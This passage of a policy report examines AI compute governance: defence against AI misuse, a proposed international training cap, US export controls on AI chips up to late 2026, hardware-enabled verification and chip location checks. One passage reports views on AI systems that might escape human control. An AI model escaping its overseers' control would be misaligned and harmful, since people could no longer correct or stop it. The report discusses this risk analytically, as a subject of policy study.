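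Governments could also use the most advanced models for defence. A leading model might find weaknesses in widely used software, so that programmers could repair them before attackers with weaker models found them. A large developer also has the compute to run far more copies of its model than most attackers could. But Pilz and colleagues do not expect companies to build such defences unprompted, and think governments may have to pay for them. Some defences would need access to sensitive networks, and protecting people from AI-written manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages. The defenders' advantage is largest against individuals and smallest against states, which can train models close to the frontier themselves.

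Much of the preparation involves no advanced AI. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, helping them change their security practices, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Kapoor and Narayanan are most concerned about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack security staff. They want governments to pay for simulated attacks on these organisations and reward researchers who report weaknesses. They point to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites and worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies and security researchers responded with rewards for reported flaws, automated testing and faster repairs, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

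There are other places to intervene against biological attacks, since knowledge alone does not produce a weapon. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials and control laboratory equipment. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, better outbreak detection, and vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and offers these measures as examples of the scale of effort she has in mind.

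Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to restrict a capability itself if attackers would keep the advantage despite all this. They recommend preparing for this because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will favour attack. A developer could give vetted researchers access to a model while keeping its parameters private, and governments could forbid particular lines of research. Developers could also agree to pause together when they reached a capability they judged too dangerous. This would be most likely to work while few of them could produce it.

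### The time that preparation needs

All of these measures take time, and some could take years. A hospital system cannot replace its computers in a few months, and vaccine research often takes longer. Toner therefore supports limited delays, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while before anyone releases an equivalent openly. She admits that a delay may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restrictions gain only months, the case for finding a way to gain more time is stronger, although they conclude that governments should start preparing immediately.

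Whether verification gains time depends on the rule it enforces. In the earlier example, a leader has a budget of $100 million, a smaller actor has $1 million, and costs fall threefold a year. Without any limit, the leader reaches a new capability 4.2 years before the smaller actor. If states cap training budgets at $10 million and verify the cap perfectly, the leader reaches the capability 2.1 years later than it otherwise would, but the smaller actor reaches it on the same date. The cap therefore halves the warning that society receives without delaying the spread.

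A real cap would probably do better than that. Leading developers produce many of the algorithmic advances that lower costs for others, so capping them might slow that decline, and nobody can steal or publish a model that does not exist. Still, the example shows why a cap on the frontier is a poor substitute for preparation. Pilz and colleagues see the same problem with a long pause by leading developers, since falling costs would bring the dangerous capability within reach of a growing number of others. Verification that monitors the frontier without capping it preserves the full interval and lets governments check whether they are told promptly about new capabilities.

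Governments may also fail to use the time they have. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government's record on resilience is poor. Preparation requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. They respond that governments need to get better at ordinary policymaking, partly because a society that had relied on restriction would suffer more if a technical breakthrough suddenly made training cheap. But giving up on verification will not make a disorganised government better at protecting its hospitals.

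### Harms without an adequate defence

More time helps only if a defence exists. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that wider access to a capability helps defenders as well as attackers, so the net effect depends on which side gains more and how quickly defenders adopt what is available. Either side can use a tool that finds software flaws, but programmers who use it before releasing a product have a head start. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect automated searches for such flaws to favour defence.

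Biology may be less favourable. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that existing controls on dangerous materials and equipment would work equally well against attackers who used AI. That is true of each attempt, but if AI made more people capable of an attack, the controls would have to stop more attempts, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

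The case for adaptation is weakest for AI systems that might escape human control. Toner excludes this danger from her argument because societies have long experience with people misusing powerful tools but none with machines smarter than people. Narayanan and Kapoor call such a catastrophe speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero, and expect developers to catch unreliable systems before anyone gives them important work. Pilz and colleagues take the possibility more seriously. They argue that a model nobody could control would be little use for defence, and that falling costs would allow more actors to build one even if every leading developer refused. Preventing that might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they doubt that even these measures would give governments full control.

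## The case for limiting where AI chips can go

AI compute would be easier to oversee if fewer people held the chips. Two groups want to limit the spread of chips. Researchers who fear that nobody could control a far more capable AI system want a cap on training that binds every country. Many US officials and legislators want to keep advanced chips away from China and other rivals while American companies continue to develop AI. The two aims are hard to pursue together, because a global cap requires China's cooperation and the main purpose of US export controls is to hold China back.

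### A cap on training in every country

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They believe developers are not on track to make such a system safe, so they would postpone it until someone solves that problem, possibly for decades. They doubt a smaller agreement would be enough. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years.

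The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Developers have already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit many times. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would let people keep using models like these but ban training new ones on the same scale.

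To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and gather large groups of chips into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and their first task would be to tell whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one. Gathering chips partly makes up for how few have built-in verification mechanisms, because inspectors on site can check chips without them. Scher and colleagues still want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips eventually, since these would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

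The 16-chip limit supports the ban much better than it supports the approval rule. At full speed, which real training never achieves, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP but only a week to perform 10²². The coalition would therefore need other evidence to enforce the approval rule on medium-sized runs.

Scher and colleagues would monitor older chips as well as new ones, because older chips can still be enough for a forbidden run even as their share of the total shrinks. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding some chips back. The coalition they propose would instead search for chips using sales records, mandatory reports, data on power use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

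The treaty also bans some AI research, which is its most unusual provision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three, and it would eventually have to cover ordinary consumer computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep a compute limit meaningful for decades. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

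Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually act to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence between states. They argue against waiting for a clearer sign of danger, because a cap on training cannot contain a model that already exists.

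### Why a lower threshold means more parties to check

Other proposals for a cap differ in where they set the limit and who can change it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into hardware, a global chip registry, and export and production controls. It reports that regulatory proposals often use 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second as a limit for a cluster. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s, roughly 6,000 times as many as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored site. That treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run is at the bottom of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten found in treaty proposals.

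Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that a new international agency modelled on the IAEA set the limit. Chip holders would at first report how much computation their chips performed, and later the hardware would report it directly to the agency. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presents a draft moratorium that borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

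Al Ramiah and colleagues explain how an expert panel might decide when to lower a limit. The panel would give new models a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, the panel would lower the limit to match. The panel would not use test results as the limit itself, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that testing is still imprecise, so the panel would need a large safety margin.

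A regulator who lowers the threshold has to check more people. The table below shows how many chips would reach each threshold in 30 days and how many separate groups of that size the world's chips could form. It assumes the world has 20 million chips, each as fast as an H100 and running at full speed.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Chips needed for a 30-day run | Most groups that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
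| 10²⁷ | 386,000 | 52 |
| 10²⁶ | 38,600 | 520 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,860 | 5,200 |
| 10²⁴ | 386 | 52,000 |
| 10²² | 4 | 5.2 million |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers are much smaller because a few companies hold a large part of the stock. Forecasts of actual training runs also rise more slowly as the threshold falls. For 2028, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts about twice as many models above 10²⁵ FLOP as above 10²⁶. But a verifier has to account for everyone who could break the rule, including chip owners who have no plans to train a model. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP covers a few very large companies and governments. A limit of 10²⁴ covers anyone with a few hundred chips, and a limit of 16 H100-equivalents covers the owner of three ordinary eight-chip servers. The verifier has to identify each of these owners and arrange access to their chips, which often requires another government's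 consent.

In return, a low threshold lasts longer. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, each tenfold cut in the threshold adds about two years (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1) before developers can reach that capability within the limit. Choosing 10²⁴ over 10²⁷ would add a little over six years. Scher and colleagues prefer the low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because they think a threshold set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or controllable would have little reason to accept so many inspections.

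### US export policy from January 2025 to November 2026

National export controls need no agreement with the country they target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has expanded its controls on AI chips unevenly since October 2022. Its most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and controlled exports of some AI models' parameters. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security conditions.

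The compliance date for most of the rule was 15 May 2025. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the policy, mentions protests from industry and US allies at the time. BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one.

In the meantime, BIS loosened part of the policy. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and Macau, and replaced it with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers also had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised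 remote access.

Remote access had become the main gap in the controls, because Chinese companies could rent computing power from chips they could not lawfully buy. An October 2023 rule prohibited exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention rented computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips, as companies built data centres there to rent computing power to Chinese customers.

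### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and replaces its worldwide licensing system with narrower controls. BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. As an "interim final rule", it already applies while BIS collects public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

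The rule measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bits per operation

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs. The new controls apply when a data centre provides access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, would exceed this amount. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import more than twice that amount every year without a licence.

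An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran. BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network. It also counts indirect access, such as when a customer based elsewhere trains models for a Chinese company. It exempts only commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for online shops and social media.

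Exporters cannot avoid the rule by not asking who the final users are. BIS expects them to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knew about the restricted use unless the exporter resolves the problem before shipping. A data centre that starts serving restricted customers above the threshold after the sale also needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

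Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for approved organisations. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design advanced chips and have foreign factories make them.

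The threshold suits a policy of slowing rivals, but it is far too high for an international cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At full speed, 758 H100s would perform that many operations in about 15 days and reach 10²⁵ in about five months. The rule also does not limit the computing power that American companies use themselves. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, stated the aim openly, saying the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

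BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of its restrictions on remote access to AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. It now says that the 2023 rule already applied where a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's capacity. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

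### The bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented computing power. The MATCH Act would pressure allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment for China. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, which could make it harder for a future president to loosen them. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their chips are.

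None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, when The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report on them. Several legislators want to attach them to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version of that bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after the Senate had failed to open debate on it. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a version that had passed only a Senate committee. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

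### What export rules add to verification

Export controls can raise the known share of compute, although BIS did not design them to. The monthly reports are the clearest example. According to National Law Review (2026), each report must list the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A chip registry would need most of this information and would also have to identify each chip and track it through later sales. The reports cover only shipments to US-owned recipients in five countries, but licence applications should give BIS similar information about other recipients in those countries.

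The customer checks add information about who rents the chips. Under the new rule, a data centre that wants to keep buying advanced chips must identify its customers and their owners, and share enough of this information with its suppliers to satisfy BIS. Companies hold the information unless BIS asks for it, and it covers only customers' identities. A verifier could still use it to decide which data centres to inspect.

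Licensing can also reduce the number of places a verifier has to watch, because fewer countries will hold large numbers of advanced chips if BIS refuses licences for some destinations. Before granting a licence, BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, which gives governments that want chips a reason to improve their records. Malaysia may already be doing so. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), a minor news outlet.

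These gains are limited because the system relies on paperwork. An exporter relies on what the data centre tells it, and the data centre relies on what its customers say. The rule requires no technical check of where a chip is or what it is doing, so false documents and smuggling remain possible. It also does not apply to data centres inside the United States because, as National Law Review notes, chips installed there have never been exported. The rule therefore does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing power from an American data centre, or the largest American developers, which an international cap would have to cover first.

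Export controls contribute least to the working share. China has no reason to open its data centres to American inspectors under a rule designed to deny it chips, and the rule gives the United States no right to inspect them. The system also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies already hold or that Chinese factories make. These chips matter most for an agreement between the two countries, and only a treaty that gave China something in return could bring them under inspection.

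### The cost to allies and chipmakers

American chipmakers argue that restrictions will weaken the industry they are supposed to protect. In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) said that overseas customers make up more than 80% of US semiconductor sales and that this income pays for the research that keeps US technology ahead. SIA (2025) complained that other governments were negotiating trade deals to give their own companies better access to foreign markets while the United States had negotiated none.

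The SIA represents companies that would lose sales. Its 80% figure covers all semiconductors, so it greatly overstates the share of income that controls on AI chips put at risk. Controls would cost Nvidia little in China, where the company said in August 2026 that its data-centre revenue was close to zero, according to The Standard. Southeast Asia is a more serious concern for Nvidia, which warned in July that the proposed controls could have "a material impact on our business".

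Allies and partners have a stronger complaint, because the rules burden them over a contest between two other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule required licences for most of the world, which helps explain why so many of them protested. The 2026 rule names only five countries, but it favours American companies within them. A US cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Holland & Knight warns that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rules for factories, and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

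Supporters can reply that BIS has replaced a worldwide system with controls on specific risks, and that it will consider applications from the five countries case by case. How much the rule harms these countries will depend on how quickly BIS decides and how often it refuses, and after three weeks there is no record of either. An international cap would burden allies more, since it would stop their developers from training large models. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They concede that their plan would give up some benefits of AI, end the US lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept this because they think the alternative could be human extinction.

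### The incentive to build rival supply chains

US export controls are more likely than a shared treaty to cause the decoupling that Sastry and colleagues warned about, because a country that can't buy or rent advanced chips has a stronger reason to make its own.

Supporters of controls usually respond by proposing to extend them to chipmaking equipment, as the MATCH Act would. A country that wants its own chip factories still needs machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and engineers to maintain them. Restricting access to these could delay a rival supply chain for years, given how long ASML's technology took to develop, but it also strengthens the motive to develop substitutes. If China succeeded, the United States would have gained time, but a future treaty would have to cover a large stock of chips for which no foreign government had records.

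An international cap reduces this incentive for its members because they keep access to chips in monitored sites and help govern the agreement. Countries that stay outside would still face export controls, which Scher and colleagues want strictly enforced. They expect nearly every country to join if the United States and China do, but China's choice would be harder to influence if it had already built its own supply chain. They also warn that the longer governments wait, the more hardware will spread and supply bottlenecks will loosen. By this reasoning, the time export controls gain is useful for verification only if governments use some of it to negotiate.

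### Concentration of power

Both policies would give a few governments great control over a technology that others want. The proposed treaty would gather chips in monitored sites, track researchers and give final authority to a council whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they think perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting abuse of the treaty's powers through multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency, and note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research.

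Their comparison is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. If superintelligence is far off or impossible, the treaty creates a powerful surveillance system to prevent something that would not have happened. The treaty's long duration makes this worse, because a council set up for an emergency could remain in charge for decades. Milton Mueller's warning that control of AI would grow into control of computing also applies, since the treaty would monitor anyone with more than 16 chips and ban some research.

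US export controls do not interfere with ordinary users, but they concentrate power in the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add countries to its list, and it says it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or lowering their status in the export control system. Two administrations have changed the rules repeatedly in less than two years, so a foreign government cannot be sure it will still receive chips after building data centres for them. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress supervise some of these decisions, but it would give foreign governments no say in them.

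The control that makes these countries easier to monitor may also make them less willing to cooperate. If American cloud companies own most of the chips in Southeast Asia, BIS can collect records from a few large firms under its own jurisdiction. But the host governments would have less compute of their own and less influence over how anyone uses it, and might see inspections as serving American companies. They would then consent mainly because they needed American chips, and could stop once they had another supplier.

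## The case for letting chips spread with verification built in

Officials decide on an export licence before the chips leave the country. Afterwards they have little more than paperwork to show whether they chose well, which is a reason to refuse doubtful buyers. Supporters of built-in verification want to make sales conditional on continued checks of where a chip is and what its owner does with it. Officials could then approve sales that they now refuse. More countries would have advanced chips, and more of those chips would have verification built in.

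### What the seller and the buyer each get

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple compare today's AI market to the used-car trade before the odometer. Buyers hesitated because they could not tell how worn a car was. Once odometers recorded mileage, honest sellers could prove how far their cars had been driven. An AI developer who wants to prove that a model passed a safety test faces a similar problem. An outside auditor needs access to the model, which is often the developer's most valuable property, and even then can't be sure that nobody altered it after the test. A signed report from the chip could supply the evidence directly.

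Suppose a foreign company wants to buy 5,000 H100s, and the exporting government is unsure whether to approve the sale. At full speed, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks. An official who worries about large training runs must either refuse the sale or approve it and trust the buyer. With a working verification mechanism, the official could approve the sale on condition that no run on those chips exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The government would learn of any breach, and a stricter version of the mechanism would stop the run.

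The buyer gets chips it could not otherwise have, and loses less privacy than it would to inspectors. The checking happens beside the chip, so the buyer doesn't have to send its model or data to anyone. The buyer could also use the mechanism to protect itself, such as by confirming that a model it rents is the one that passed the tests. Developers could sell models abroad that run only on these chips, which would make the models harder to steal and their safeguards harder to remove.

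Ammann and Dalrymple considered doing all this in software. Cryptographers can prove some facts about a computation without revealing its contents, but the methods take far too much computing power to use for AI. Monitoring software is also easy to tamper with unless its security starts in the hardware.

They don't expect the industry to build the hardware in time, because no company has the right mix of skills and incentives, and data centres will install a large part of the world's future AI hardware in the next few years. They propose a three-year public research programme costing about $30 million, roughly the price of 1,000 H100s. It would pay for a prototype and open technical standards, which companies would then have to turn into products. Three years is near the optimistic end of the expert estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected.

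### Inside a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

The proposal rests on a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Dalrymple, who had the original idea, and Ammann are among the co-authors.

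The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. It can read the data and instructions passing in either direction, and it can encrypt and sign whatever leaves. The guarantee processors in a cluster can also authenticate one another's messages and combine their records. A developer who trained a model on 5,000 chips could therefore give a verifier one signed statement that the total computation stayed below the limit, without disclosing the exact amount. Ammann and Dalrymple add an interlock, a direct connection to the path that data takes through the AI chip, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the rest of the server.

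The enclosure protects both processors from people who can physically reach them. If its sensors detect tampering, a separate system wipes any secrets stored inside, including the key that signs the statements, so a thief could no longer produce a believable false one. The system could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses in it. Petrie and colleagues keep this system apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which matters to a buyer who fears that a foreign government might destroy its data centre.

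The rules are software. The mildest version of the device has no rules and only produces evidence. Stricter versions enforce rules, such as requiring any model trained above a certain size to include particular safety features. The power to write those rules could belong to the chip's owner, to one government, or to a group of states that must agree on every change. Petrie and colleagues think that if the rules were reliable enough, governments would have less need to control who could use the chips, because even a hostile user could not break them.

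Rules and security software need updating, so a device might disable its chip unless it installed an update every three months. This is the most delicate part of the design for a buyer, because whoever signs the updates can stop the chips from working by withholding one. If only the United States signed them, a Malaysian company would own chips that a foreign government could switch off. If several states had to sign, none could impose a rule alone, but one might delay an update it disliked. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider extending the existing rules during a disagreement, with a baseline set to fall back on.

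States would also need to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from each side could review an open design and demand a reason for every choice in it. If the states could not cooperate on such a review, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one processor would then be of little use without a matching weakness in the other. The duplication might raise the cost of the security features from, say, 5% of the AI chip's price to 10%.

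Even a perfect device could enforce only some of the conditions a seller might want. Petrie and colleagues point out that a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them. A government could therefore set conditions on the size of a training run or the safeguards on a model, but it could not make a chip refuse every user with bad intentions.

Like other compute-based schemes, flexHEGs would govern only the work that needs the most compute. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if models trained on flexHEG chips could leave them only in encrypted form, the rules would also cover the many smaller users who later run those models. This would work until somebody trained an equivalent model on other chips, which the falling costs described by Pilz and colleagues make likely in time.

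Export policy was supposed to create the first large market for flexHEGs. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, certain approved data centres in middle-tier countries would have needed strict security from 2026 to run controlled models. Petrie and colleagues suggested that governments might later require early flexHEGs there and allow wider sales in return. BIS has since rescinded the rule, which removed the most concrete incentive for their plan. The US measure now closest to becoming law is much more modest and deals mainly with where chips are.

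### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate an AI chip, because its signals are too weak to pass through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main alternative, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that nobody prepared the reply in advance. The server records the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer. Since no signal can travel faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance:

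maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. A cautious verifier could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, in case the signal did not spend the whole journey in fibre.

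| Round-trip time | Maximum distance, fibre | Maximum distance, vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur receives its reply after 10 milliseconds. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 km away, too far for such a fast reply, so the chip cannot be there. It could still be in Singapore. If the reply took 50 milliseconds, the verifier would have only a reason to look further, since the chip might be in China or next door on a slow connection. With several servers in different places, the verifier could narrow the chip's location to the area within range of all of them.

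The method also appears cheap. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, estimated that the necessary firmware change might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months, according to Transformer. They thought the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so a verifier might not have to buy any.

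A more recent assessment reached a similar conclusion, though only a second-hand account of it is available. Infobae, citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that checks of this kind were cheaper than site inspections or sworn statements from companies. *MIT Technology Review* also considered them the hardest to evade.

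But a reply time shows only where a chip is, not how it is used. The Chinese company Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 processors from Oracle in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Even a perfect location check would only confirm that those chips were where they were supposed to be. A flexHEG could also report on the work the chips do, so seller and buyer could agree on much more than location.

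### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the House on 15 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In late June, the bill's main House sponsor, Huizenga, offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

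Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to recommend suitable mechanisms to Congress and 270 days to propose regulations. Within a year, up from 180 days in the original bill, every advanced AI chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" able to show whether someone had illegally diverted it.

The term "mechanism" includes location checks through landmark servers, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and periodic statements from a reliable company that it can account for all its chips. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so some exporters might comply without changing their chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, rightly objects that audits should be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can prepare.

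Huizenga's text would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, meaning a way to disable a chip remotely, or any location check that needed physical changes to the hardware. It would not apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American companies competing with foreign chipmakers that don't face such rules, but it would first have to give Congress a detailed justification.

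The most useful provision for verification more broadly may be a record-keeping power. Commerce could record the location and current user of each exported chip, and require companies to supply the information. The resulting registry of American chip exports would raise the known share of compute far more than the monthly reports that BIS now collects. But Commerce would not have to create the registry, and nobody outside the US government would have a right to see it.

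The Act contains less of the bargain that Ammann and Dalrymple describe. A 2025 draft filed with the House Rules Committee predicted that the mechanisms would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to international partners. Huizenga's version requires Commerce to report any recommendations it has for loosening the rules on chips that carry a mechanism, but Commerce does not have to make any or approve additional sales. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) projects that BIS would refuse more licences under the committee's version. That is plausible in the short run, since better information will expose some bad buyers, but the Act gives foreign governments little assurance of getting more chips.

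The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Act would cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mostly for ten additional staff. It also expects the Act's new obligations to cost private companies less than $214 million a year. That second figure is a poor guide to the cost of the mechanisms, because the budget rules do not count conditions attached to an export licence as new obligations. It covers only companies that need no licence but would have to answer requests for information.

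The Act is now close to passing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the Act's text had changed little. When she wrote, the negotiators had not released the text and Congress had not voted on the package, so some of the June provisions could still differ in the final law.

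### The objections of the chip industry

The chipmakers' association SIA (2026) opposed the Act in March and called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an earlier joint letter to the House committee, CCIA and other industry associations asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with industry engineers and NIST, the US standards agency, before requiring anything.

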